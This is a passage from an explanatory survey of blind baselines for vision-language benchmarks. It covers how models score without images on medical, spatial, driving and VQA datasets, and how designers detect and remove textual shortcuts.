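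Brown and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's blind scores rose with the size of its language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Video-MME and CV-Bench fell in between, with both a larger language model and the visual input raising scores.

The MMMU result makes progress on that benchmark hard to interpret. A developer could get a better score on this test of visual understanding by switching to a larger language model, without changing the vision encoder. Comparisons between models have the same problem if one has a more knowledgeable language model. Each new model needs its own blind score, reported next to its ordinary one.

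The flat scores on VSI-Bench are evidence against knowledge shortcuts that depend on facts only large models have learned. They don't rule out shortcuts that use facts every model has learned. Even the smallest LLaVA-OneVision was probably trained on enough text to give a reasonable height for a refrigerator, so a larger version wouldn't do much better on that question. The flat scores also don't rule out statistical shortcuts, because an untuned model hasn't had a chance to learn that "2" is the most common answer to VSI-Bench's counting questions.

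A more capable model doesn't always have a higher blind score. In the figures from Asadi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro scores 5 to 13 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini-2.5-Pro, with the images on all three benchmarks, and 5 to 13 points lower without them. The newer model is unlikely to have less medical knowledge. It may decline to answer more often, or reason differently when the image is missing, but the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. A fall in blind accuracy from one generation of models to the next may therefore reflect only a change in the models' behaviour, not any property of the benchmark.

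### Diagnostic quizzes from medical journals

Questions in medical benchmarks often include a short case history along with the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six models on two sets of such questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The images include X-rays, photographs of skin and slides of tissue.

| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
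|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

On JAMA, most models lost less than four points without the images. A doctor who reads a detailed case history can often name the likely diagnosis before looking at the picture, so the small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the models, but it does mean that the JAMA score mostly measures medical reasoning from text. The NEJM score depends more on the images, and it separates models that score about the same without them. Without images, o4-mini was within a point of o3, but with them it was five points behind.

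The case histories explain only part of the models' scores without images. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM items that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, many of which consist of little more than the question "What is the diagnosis?" Each item has five options, so random guessing would get about 35 right (20%) and rarely more than 45. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% (66 correct answers) without them. The scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without images were nearly the same as GPT-5's. The models were clearly using information that the clinicians had not noticed.

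### Chest X-rays and the habit of saying yes

A model's score without the image can also come from a habit of answering that happens to match the answer key. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Most of the questions ask whether a particular finding is present. The better of two text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3%. Two systems that received the X-rays scored lower, at 47.9% and 46.6%, while the best, Gemma-4-26B, scored 68.8%.

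MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about findings, and its scores on two parts of the test suggest that it was not using medical knowledge to work out which findings were likely. In one part, with 452 questions, the finding is always present, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% there, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B did with the X-rays. In another part, with 1,400 questions, the correct answer is "yes" to 650 and "no" to 750. MedGemma-27B-text scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% that a program would get by always answering "no".

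To remove the effect of such habits, Lotfinia and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on items whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on items whose answer is "no". Any constant answer gets 50%. On the questions about findings, MedGemma-27B-text had a balanced accuracy of 49.4%, so it had no useful information about individual patients. (The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on radiology questions did much better on a different benchmark, but it had learned from that benchmark's own training items.)

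Lotfinia and colleagues tested vision-language models with the X-rays removed. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of the questions about findings, so it kept none of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86.0% by answering "no" almost every time. When the researchers instead swapped one patient's X-ray for another's, both Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B changed their answers in ways that followed the new image. The gap between these two models after removal therefore mostly reflected how they respond to a missing image rather than how much they depend on the image when it is present.

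### Where removing the image hurts

On some tests, a model without the image does little better than guessing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models on POPE, A-OKVQA and MME, using yes/no answers for all three. All seven models fell to nearly 50% without the images. In POPE, the model has to say whether a given object, such as a baseball glove, is in a photograph, and the question alone gives little reason to answer yes or no.

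Lan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no". On POPE items whose correct answer is "yes", the probability of "yes" was well above that of "no" with the image, and close to it without the image. The near-chance accuracy therefore reflects a real lack of preference between the two answers. This is good evidence that these models need some visual input on POPE, but it doesn't show that they need to see the object in question, since the rest of the scene may be enough.

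Designers can also use the blind test while developing questions. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) present PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture, in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*. They tested models on the questions without the images, and rewrote or removed those that the models could answer. They report that text alone is not enough to solve the finished benchmark. Most of the questions require cultural knowledge as well as the image.

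Removing images also seems to lower accuracy on Spain's entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. García-Hidalgo (2026) gave 839 questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 configurations. The best configuration scored 94.8% overall. Accuracy was lower on questions with images than on those without, with an odds ratio of 0.33 when the models received the images and 0.11 when they did not.

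An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If a model gets 90% of the ordinary questions right, its odds are 9 to 1. A ratio of 0.33 reduces them to about 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy, and a ratio of 0.11 reduces them to about 1 to 1, or 50%. The 95% intervals around the two ratios (0.21 to 0.53 and 0.08 to 0.16) don't overlap, so the difference is probably not chance. But the difference measures the effect of withholding the images only if both ratios come from the same questions and models. Accuracy is also lower when the images are supplied, which shows that questions with images are harder for these models or that the models read the images badly.

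### Constant answers to questions about 3D objects

Exam scores fell sharply without the images, but a score that stays the same can be just as uninformative. One set of computer-generated questions is about objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Without the images, three models did much worse on several of the tasks and about as well as before on others. All three answered "0" to every question about how the colours connect and were right 51% of the time. They answered "3" every time they were asked how many floors of the object are visible and were right 43% of the time.

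The models repeatedly gave a plausible number that the generator happened to produce often, which requires no knowledge of the particular object. A better comparison for such tasks than chance accuracy is the score from always giving the most common correct answer, because the tasks have no fixed list of options to pick from at random. That score is at least 51% and 43% here. A model given the images that doesn't beat it has not shown that it can do the task.

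The order of the options can also let a model answer without the image. In one version of a task about an object's volume, the correct answer was always the third of five options. Gemma-4-31B, without any images, chose the third option every time and scored 100%. This version was a deliberate control, and few real benchmarks have such an obvious pattern. On the tasks in the same set with randomly ordered options, always choosing the same position would score between about 37% and 51%.

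If a model gives the same answer to every question, its blind accuracy shows how often that answer is correct in the answer key, not what the model knows. This is easy to detect by examining the model's answers. Reports of blind tests usually give only the accuracy, so readers can't tell how often this happens on better-known benchmarks.

### Prompts, refusals and "unknown"

Prompt wording can change a blind score by several points. In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues used the same prompts with and without images. The MMMU-Pro prompt tells the model to answer from the provided images and adds, "You MUST select exactly one answer." This pushes a model to choose an option when it would otherwise point out that the image is missing. The prompts also name the benchmark, which can raise blind accuracy.

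GPT-5.1 scored lower in most subjects when told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, better with it in 5 and equally well in 2, a split too uneven to be chance. Asadi and colleagues think that a model that answers as if there were an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it has been told there is none. A simpler explanation is that the warning makes the model's answers more cautious or shortens its reasoning. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it changed only the prompt and recorded only the accuracy.

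More reasoning also seems to raise blind scores. Asadi and colleagues found that the models' extended reasoning modes improved accuracy both with and without images. Their comparison is slightly mismatched, because they ran the GPT model at high reasoning effort with images and at medium effort without them. At high effort without images, it sometimes got stuck in endless loops. On a few datasets, they found no significant difference between the two settings.

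Refusals can have a much larger effect. On the 175 NEJM items that need the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% blind, below the 20% expected from guessing, because it frequently refused to answer. Gu and colleagues note that refusing may be the more appropriate behaviour. If they had replaced each refusal with a random option, GPT-4o's expected score could have been as high as 23%. Refusals may also account for part of its 30-point fall on the full NEJM set, in which case the fall is a poor measure of how much GPT-4o relies on images.

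Scoring rules for wrongly formatted answers also affect the results. Many of Qwen2-7B's blind answers on CV-Bench begin with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit of a random guess, and the model scored 47.3%, which is above chance. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the score to about 42%, which is roughly chance.

Letting models say that they don't know has had less effect than one might expect. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option, but without an image, six of their seven models never chose it. The seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it 11% of the time. When they instead mixed heavy noise into the image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" about 80% of the time. These two models can evidently use the option when an image is unreadable, but they don't use it when the image is missing.

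In a similar test, Gu and colleagues replaced one of the five options with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five percentage points. A guesser who never picks "Unknown" would gain exactly five, because the odds improve from one in five to one in four. The change apparently made the question easier by removing a wrong answer.

### Knowledge, memory and luck

Most of the benchmarks above are public, and the medical ones have often been online in some form for years. VQA-RAD, for example, takes its images from MedPix, an open database of medical cases. A high score on it without the images could reflect either medical knowledge or prior exposure to the cases.

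Changing the answer options while still withholding the image can narrow down the explanations for how a model answers without it. Gu and colleagues did this with the 175 NEJM items, keeping the correct diagnosis and replacing wrong options with ones from other items. GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell as more options were replaced, from 37.7% with none replaced to 20.0%, or chance, with all four replaced. With the images, the same changes raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easier to rule out.

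This result makes it unlikely that GPT-5 was simply picking common diagnoses, since that strategy should have kept some of its advantage against the new options. The useful information seems to have been in the original combination of options. People may write wrong options as variations on the right one, which would make the option most similar to the others likely to be correct. GPT-5 may also have seen the item online and recognised it by its options. Replacing the options removes both clues, so the experiment doesn't show which one GPT-5 used.

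Gu and colleagues also shuffled the original options, because a model may have learned where the correct answer tends to be. GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 fell by similar amounts. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5's fall amounts to only ten items, and shuffling raised its accuracy with the images by eight items. Gu and colleagues attribute the rise partly to random variation, which could also explain much of the fall.

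Luck is easier to measure, but repeating a question doesn't remove all of it. Yuan and colleagues counted an item as guessable if more than half of its 40 blind answers were correct. If all 40 were independent random guesses among four options, an item would pass this test about twice in 10,000 times. But models don't guess that way. Suppose instead that each of the five models independently picks one option, without any relevant knowledge, and gives it all eight times. The item then passes if at least three of the five picks are correct, which happens about 10% of the time. If the models all pick the same option because they were trained on similar text, the figure is 25%.

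PoVisLE has a stricter rule for multiple-choice questions. Kołos and colleagues rotate the options and count a question as correct only if the model chooses the right answer in every position. With four options, independent random guesses succeed one time in 256, and a model that always picks the first option never succeeds. But a model that consistently prefers one option because of its wording, without knowing the answer, still has a one in four chance of passing.

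## Text-only models trained on a benchmark's own questions

Researchers can train a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and test it on the rest. This can reveal patterns in the answers that a blind test of an untuned model misses. For example, the answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2".

Training helps because it changes the model's answer prior. Let p(a | q) be how often answer a is correct in the benchmark for questions like q. Without the input, the best strategy is always to give the most common answer, so the highest possible blind accuracy is the average over all questions of

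max_a p(a | q).

An untuned model has to use its own estimate of p(a | q), which comes from text about the world. Suppose that the answer to "How many chairs are in this room?" is "2" in 55% of a benchmark's items and "3" in 15%. A model that guesses "2" half the time and "3" half the time will score 35%. After training on a few hundred of these items, it will have learned that "2" is the most common answer, so it will always say "2" and score 55%.

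### The question-only baseline of 2015

Question-only models date back to the first large dataset of questions about photographs, *VQA* (2015). Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs, telling crowd workers to write questions that would stump a smart robot and that required the image. Answers were free text, and an answer got full credit if at least three of ten people had given it. The researchers trained a network to choose among the 1,000 most common answers, once with both the photographs and the questions and once with only the questions.

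| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% | 70.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 37.5% | 71.0% | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| People, question only | 40.8% | 67.6% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| Network, question only | 50.4% | 78.4% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Network, question and photograph | 57.8% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| People, question and photograph | 83.3% | 95.8% | 83.4% | 72.7% |

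The photographs added only about seven points to the network's score. On questions with numerical answers, the network with photographs scored just one point higher than a rule that gave the most common answer for each type of question, so it was hardly counting. ("2" made up 26% of the numerical answers.) The photographs helped most on the "other" questions, adding 13 points.

The question-only network also scored almost ten points higher than people who hadn't seen the photographs. Some of this lead may come from wording, since answers had to match exactly and the network had learned which phrases were common. But wording hardly matters for yes/no questions, and even a program that always answered "yes" did better on those than the people, who had common sense but didn't know the question writers' habits.

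Agrawal and colleagues inferred from the low human scores that common sense alone was not enough and that visual information was critical. The first conclusion is right, but the network's score shows that testing people without the image can badly underestimate what a trained model can do without it.

### The test-set stress-test

The 2015 dataset came with a large training set, but most current multimodal benchmarks have only test questions. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that designers train a text-only model on the test set itself before releasing it. Their procedure, the test-set stress-test, uses cross-validation, a standard way to train and test on the same data without testing a model on items it has trained on:

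1. Divide the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Give it the questions in the fifth fold. On a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it assigns to the correct option. On a numerical question, it gets partial credit for a close answer.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one once.

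Each question x then has a bias score s(x) from a model that never trained on it, and the benchmark's score is the average of s(x) over all questions. Subtracting the untuned model's score from this average gives the gain from training, which measures what the model learned from the other questions beyond what it already knew. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one data-centre GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

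| Benchmark | Untuned | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Untuned scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench are nearly the same, but training raised the score more than twice as much on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were made. Software generated the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, so a model has many similar questions to learn from.

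On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answers about half of the multiple-choice questions without the images, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on their text when the gain was measured by averaging probabilities. When it was measured by the share of correct answers, the gain was +5.4. Models can learn little from one MMMU question that applies to the next, since a fact about oxaloacetate doesn't help with an accounting question. The blind scores on MMMU therefore come mostly from knowledge that models already have.

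The size of the gain is also less certain for CV-Bench than for VSI-Bench. Repeated runs on VSI-Bench gave almost the same result, while the gain on CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points. Part of the CV-Bench gain could come from learning to reply with a letter.

Random folds could also let a model learn about a room from four folds and use this in the fifth, because VSI-Bench asks several questions about each room. When the researchers kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the gain was still 17.0 points. Most of what the model learned must therefore apply across rooms.

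### A random forest and the patterns it uses

A language model's score doesn't show which patterns it learned. To find out, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. They gave it features computed from the text, such as the kind of object in the question and how often each option had been correct in the other folds. It scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, where always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 34.0%, and 56.1% on CV-Bench, where chance accuracy is 41.8%.

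The forest did especially well on questions about object size, scoring 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. Nearly all of this came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the other folds. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so the average is a good answer for almost any dishwasher. The average is much less useful for ceiling lights, which have a mean of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm. Benchmark designers could remove the dishwasher questions or look for dishwashers with more unusual sizes.

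Another pattern is that some objects tend to appear first or last in a video. This pattern arises partly because the benchmark asks several questions about the same video. When all questions about a room were kept in one fold, the forest's overall score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because it did worse on questions about order of appearance.

The features used by a forest of this kind can accidentally leak the correct answer. For example, computing how often a question's correct object has been correct before requires looking up the correct object. Brown and colleagues excluded such features and suggest checking for leaks by shuffling the correct answers in the fifth fold, which should leave every feature in that fold unchanged.

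The scores for whole benchmarks are more reliable than those for single questions. When the researchers used each of the two methods to select 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal, the selections had only about 19 questions in common, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The methods ranked questions by slightly different scores, which may explain some of the disagreement. Using a different language model also changed the ranking considerably, and only about 60% of the top 1,000 questions stayed the same. A high bias score is a good reason for a designer to look at a question, but another probe might well have flagged a different one.

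### Chest X-ray questions without the X-rays

The most striking result from a trained text-only model is on ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ReXVQA*, had GPT-4o write the questions and options from radiologists' reports, without the images. The best model they tested, Google's MedGemma, scored 83.2%. On 200 cases used to compare it with three radiology residents, MedGemma scored 83.8% and the residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Pal, Lee and colleagues called this a milestone, with AI exceeding expert performance in reading chest X-rays.

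Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA's public training set with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in their comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The residents averaged 70.9%, so the model would have scored above roughly 81% if the margin is in percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in pretraining.

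The text-only model also wrote explanations for its answers, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A plausible description of an X-ray is therefore no better evidence that a model used the image than a correct answer is.

Asadi and colleagues did not identify the textual cues, but ReXVQA's published scores suggest one possibility. Five of the eight models that Pal and colleagues tested scored at least 15 points higher on questions about which findings are absent than on questions about which are present. Phi-3.5 scored 79.5% on absent findings and 36.4% on present ones. A model that recognised findings in the X-ray should do reasonably well on both, so the wording of the questions about absent findings may reveal the answer. Radiologists had reviewed samples of the questions, but people who check one question at a time are unlikely to notice a pattern that appears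 only across thousands.

The comparison with the frontier models and the residents is uneven, because only the text-only model was trained on 100,000 ReXVQA questions. A vision-language model with the same training might have scored even higher. The result still undermines the claimed milestone, because a model can outscore the residents on this test without being able to read an X-ray. It doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the X-rays.

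Besides its training, the text-only model may have benefited from ReXVQA's format, which gives it written options to compare. Most questions in the chest X-ray test by Lotfinia and colleagues have no such options, and an untuned text-only model did no better than guessing on that test.

### Driving questions before and after a rebuild

Software that writes wrong options can leave cues that neither people nor untuned models notice. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the robotaxi company Zoox found that such cues had a large effect in their own data. They started with about 60,000 ten-second clips showing traffic from above, each labeled with what one vehicle was doing, such as changing lanes or reversing. Google's Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a sentence, which became the correct option, and then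 wrote three wrong options.

The correct option appeared equally often in each position, and the researchers found no obvious giveaways in the sample of questions they read. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, 13.1 points above chance, and two other untuned models scored 5 to 8 points above chance.

They next trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the questions together with the clips. It scored 93.8%, compared with 88.7% for human experts on a sample of 360 questions. When they blanked out the video, the model still scored 91.9% on questions that didn't offer "not visible" as an option, which is 66.9 points above chance. Before training, it had scored 23.4% on those questions, so the tests of untuned models had revealed only a small part of the problem.

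To fix it, Kulgod and colleagues replaced Gemini's wrong options with correct sentences from clips with other labels, changing the name of the vehicle to match the question. Every option is now a correct answer to some question, so its style no longer shows whether it is right. A model trained on the rebuilt questions scored 27.9% without the video, 2.9 points above chance. With the video, it scored 75.7%, which rose to 88.1% when the researchers also trained the vision encoder.

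The 2.9 points may understate the cues that remain in the text. This model could learn from the video during training, so it was less likely to pick up weak textual cues. A text-only model trained on the rebuilt questions would be a stricter test.

Some benchmarks lack such cues. *WaymoQA* (2025), another set of driving questions, reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.7% without visual input and 40.5% after training on the benchmark's data. With images, training raised its score from 62.4% to 72.9%. The model could already answer some questions without images, since 39.7% is well above the 25% expected by chance, but training barely improved its ability to do so.

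*LookAnything* (2026), which introduces a model that works out where people in a picture are looking, makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. A version trained without images scored 49% and 27% on two of the tasks, while the version trained with images scored 92% and 86%. But both versions received images during testing. The first version had never trained on these questions with images, so the unfamiliar input could have kept it from using textual patterns it had learned.

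At the other extreme, a benchmark's text can give away the answer completely. Some benchmarks test whether a model recognises that a question has no valid answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained simple classifiers to pick out the unanswerable questions, giving each classifier only one kind of input. A classifier given only the text did this perfectly on one part of a benchmark called MM-UPD, and almost perfectly on another. It could detect the removed options or standard phrases that the designers had used to create the unanswerable versions. On a newer set of 300 questions, text-only accuracy was 48.2%, about the same as guessing.

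### Blind visual instruction tuning

Training without images can also improve a model's score when it is tested with images. Developers normally finish training a vision-language model with visual instruction tuning, which uses questions and answers about images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) added an earlier round with the images withheld, which they call blind visual instruction tuning. They tried it on two seven-billion-parameter models, then tested both with images on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

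| Type of benchmark | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as MMMU | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| General | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Vision-centric, such as CV-Bench | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Reading text and charts | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Overall | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Han and colleagues offer two explanations. The blind round may teach the model to follow instructions, so that the second round can focus on the images. It may also teach the model to answer from its prior knowledge. The second explanation fits the results better, because scores rose most where knowledge helps and fell where the model has to read something in the image. Better instruction-following should have helped with charts too. The changes are small, though, and ruling out an effect of more training would require a comparison with an equally long extra round of unrelated text.

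Either way, the model must have known something useful before it saw any images. In other experiments in the study, Han and colleagues pretrained 16 language models, each on a different kind of text, then gave them all the same visual training. The models that did best on vision-centric benchmarks had been pretrained on code, mathematics and academic writing, or on texts about art and food, which describe what things look like. Models apparently learn a good deal from text that helps them with visual questions, including ways of reasoning that may help them interpret an image. Some of the knowledge that lets a model answer without the image is therefore also a real skill it can use when the image is there.

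Han and colleagues advise against making the blind round standard practice. A model given no image should respond that the image is missing, but the blind round trains it to answer anyway.

### What a model could exploit and what it does exploit

As with other partial-input baselines, a high score in the stress-test doesn't show that any particular model exploits the patterns. The probe was trained on correct answers from the same test, which a model under evaluation shouldn't have seen. Brown and colleagues so treat their scores as a tool for designers, not as estimates of how models normally perform.

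A model may not need the test set to learn its patterns, because training questions from the same generator have them too. To check this, Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them with the videos. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning in videos, seems to have had similar training, since it scored 46.9 without video, while the five other models not tuned on the 10,000 questions scored between 25.9 and 32.5.

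This reply is right about blind accuracy, and anyone who reads a VSI-Bench score should ask whether the model trained on similar questions. But the figures don't show that 18.8 of the 20.4 points came from the shortcut, because the model may have learned two ways to answer the same questions and may use the video when it has one.

A later experiment shows that filtering questions with an untuned model can leave many textual patterns for a trained model to learn. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, built multiple-choice questions about short clips of actions, with similar actions as the wrong options, such as moving something left instead of right. They removed every question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without the video three times in a row. Training the model on the remaining questions with video raised its accuracy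 from 49.1% to 89.6% when tested with video and from 19.3% to 49.8% when tested without it.

The researchers then repeated the training but kept the model from changing how it processes the activation directions that text alone occupies. Across seven models, accuracy with video rose nearly as much as before, while accuracy without video rose much less. Most of the improvement with video therefore didn't depend on the shortcut, even though the shortcut had grown alongside it. VSI-Bench may be different, since training barely widened the gap between its scores with and without video.

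Shin and colleagues also argue that learning the shortcut makes a model rely less on video when it answers unfamiliar questions. On Perception Test, another video benchmark, ordinary training left accuracy with video at 61.1% but raised accuracy without it from 21.3% to 38.3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Perception Test questions have three options, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. The untuned model scored below chance only because the researchers had removed the questions it guessed correctly. A model that guessed differently would score about 33% even if it had learned nothing, which could account for 12 of the 17 points. The unchanged accuracy with video is also consistent with the model using the video as much as before.

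The driving study has more direct evidence that a model relied on the text. Some of its questions offered "not visible" as a wrong option. This is the sensible choice when the video is blank, because no vehicle is visible. The model trained on the rebuilt questions almost always chose it, so it was marked correct on only 0.2% of these questions. The model trained on the original questions was marked correct on 64.7%. In those cases it picked the answer that matched a video it couldn't see, which it could have identified only from the wording.

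## Images changed so that the expected answer is wrong

Researchers can test whether a model uses an image by keeping the question the same and changing the picture so that the usual answer is wrong. A model can say that an ostrich has two legs by counting them or by remembering that birds have two. If the picture shows an ostrich with three legs, a model that relies on memory will still answer "two" instead of "three".

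A reply to a question about a changed image can match the image, give the expected answer, or be wrong in some other way. Papers report how often models give the expected answer either as a share of all replies or as a share of errors, and the two figures can differ a lot. For example, if 40% of replies match the image and 45% give the expected answer, then 60% of replies are wrong, and the expected answer makes up 75% of those errors.

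### Paired photographs in VQA v2

The first large test of this kind used ordinary photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that in the 2015 VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the question writers could see the photographs and rarely asked about objects that weren't in them.

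Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each individual question, because balancing "yes" and "no" only across the whole dataset would still let a model learn the usual answer to each type of question. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs. A model that can't see the images has to give the same answer for both the original photograph and the one picked to match it, so it gets at most one right.

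Models trained on the old dataset did worse on the new, balanced one. The best of them, MCB, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, which Goyal and colleagues take as confirmation that the models had exploited language priors. But a question-only model fell by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB's lead over it was 12.2 points before and 12.8 after, so the images still helped about as much as before, and the language priors had been raising both models' scores. Training on a balanced set of similar size to the old one widened MCB's lead to 14.6 points, which suggests that better data can teach a model to use images more.

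The pairs also show how often a model ignores the difference between two images. The model HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph. One question asked for the colour of a banana, and every banana in the 24 similar photographs was yellow. VQA v2 therefore lacks counterexamples where priors are strongest, and later researchers produced such counterexamples by editing or generating images.

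### VQA-CP and the methods that gamed it

Changing which questions a model trains on can also make a prior wrong. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) grouped the VQA questions by opening words and answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. The resulting benchmark is called VQA-CP. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

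The table compares scores on VQA v2 with scores on the version of VQA-CP made from it. The researchers trained each model separately for each column.

| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type of question | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Network, question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
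| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because what it had learned in training pushed it towards the wrong answer. Neural Module Networks also moved ahead of Stacked Attention Networks, so the choice of test can change which model looks better. However, a model may have to answer "black" to a type of question for which "black" was never correct in training, and some of the drop probably comes from that difficulty rather than from ignoring the image.

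VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a model had overcome language priors, and researchers designed many methods to do well on it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most of these methods exploited how the benchmark was built. Answers that are common in its training set are rare in its test set, so a method can score higher by avoiding the common ones. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and most researchers tuned their methods on the test questions, which rewards this trick even if nobody intends to use it. They then checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where the more balanced answers hide the methods' use of the trick.

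Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a program that does not use the image. It counts how often each answer occurs for a type of question in training and picks answers with probabilities proportional to the inverse of those counts. If 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. Simple methods like this one beat the best published results on some types of question. If a benchmark makes the usual answer wrong in a predictable way, a model can exploit that pattern without using the image.

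### Three-legged birds and four-striped shoes

Current models learn priors in pretraining, so researchers now test them on images that conflict with common knowledge. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 images, with each picture at three sizes, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Most questions were neutral requests to count something, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

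| Item type | Change | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Logos | For example, a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 207 | 6.1% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | A piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half redrawn so that the answer reverses | 396 | 50.9% |
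| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% |

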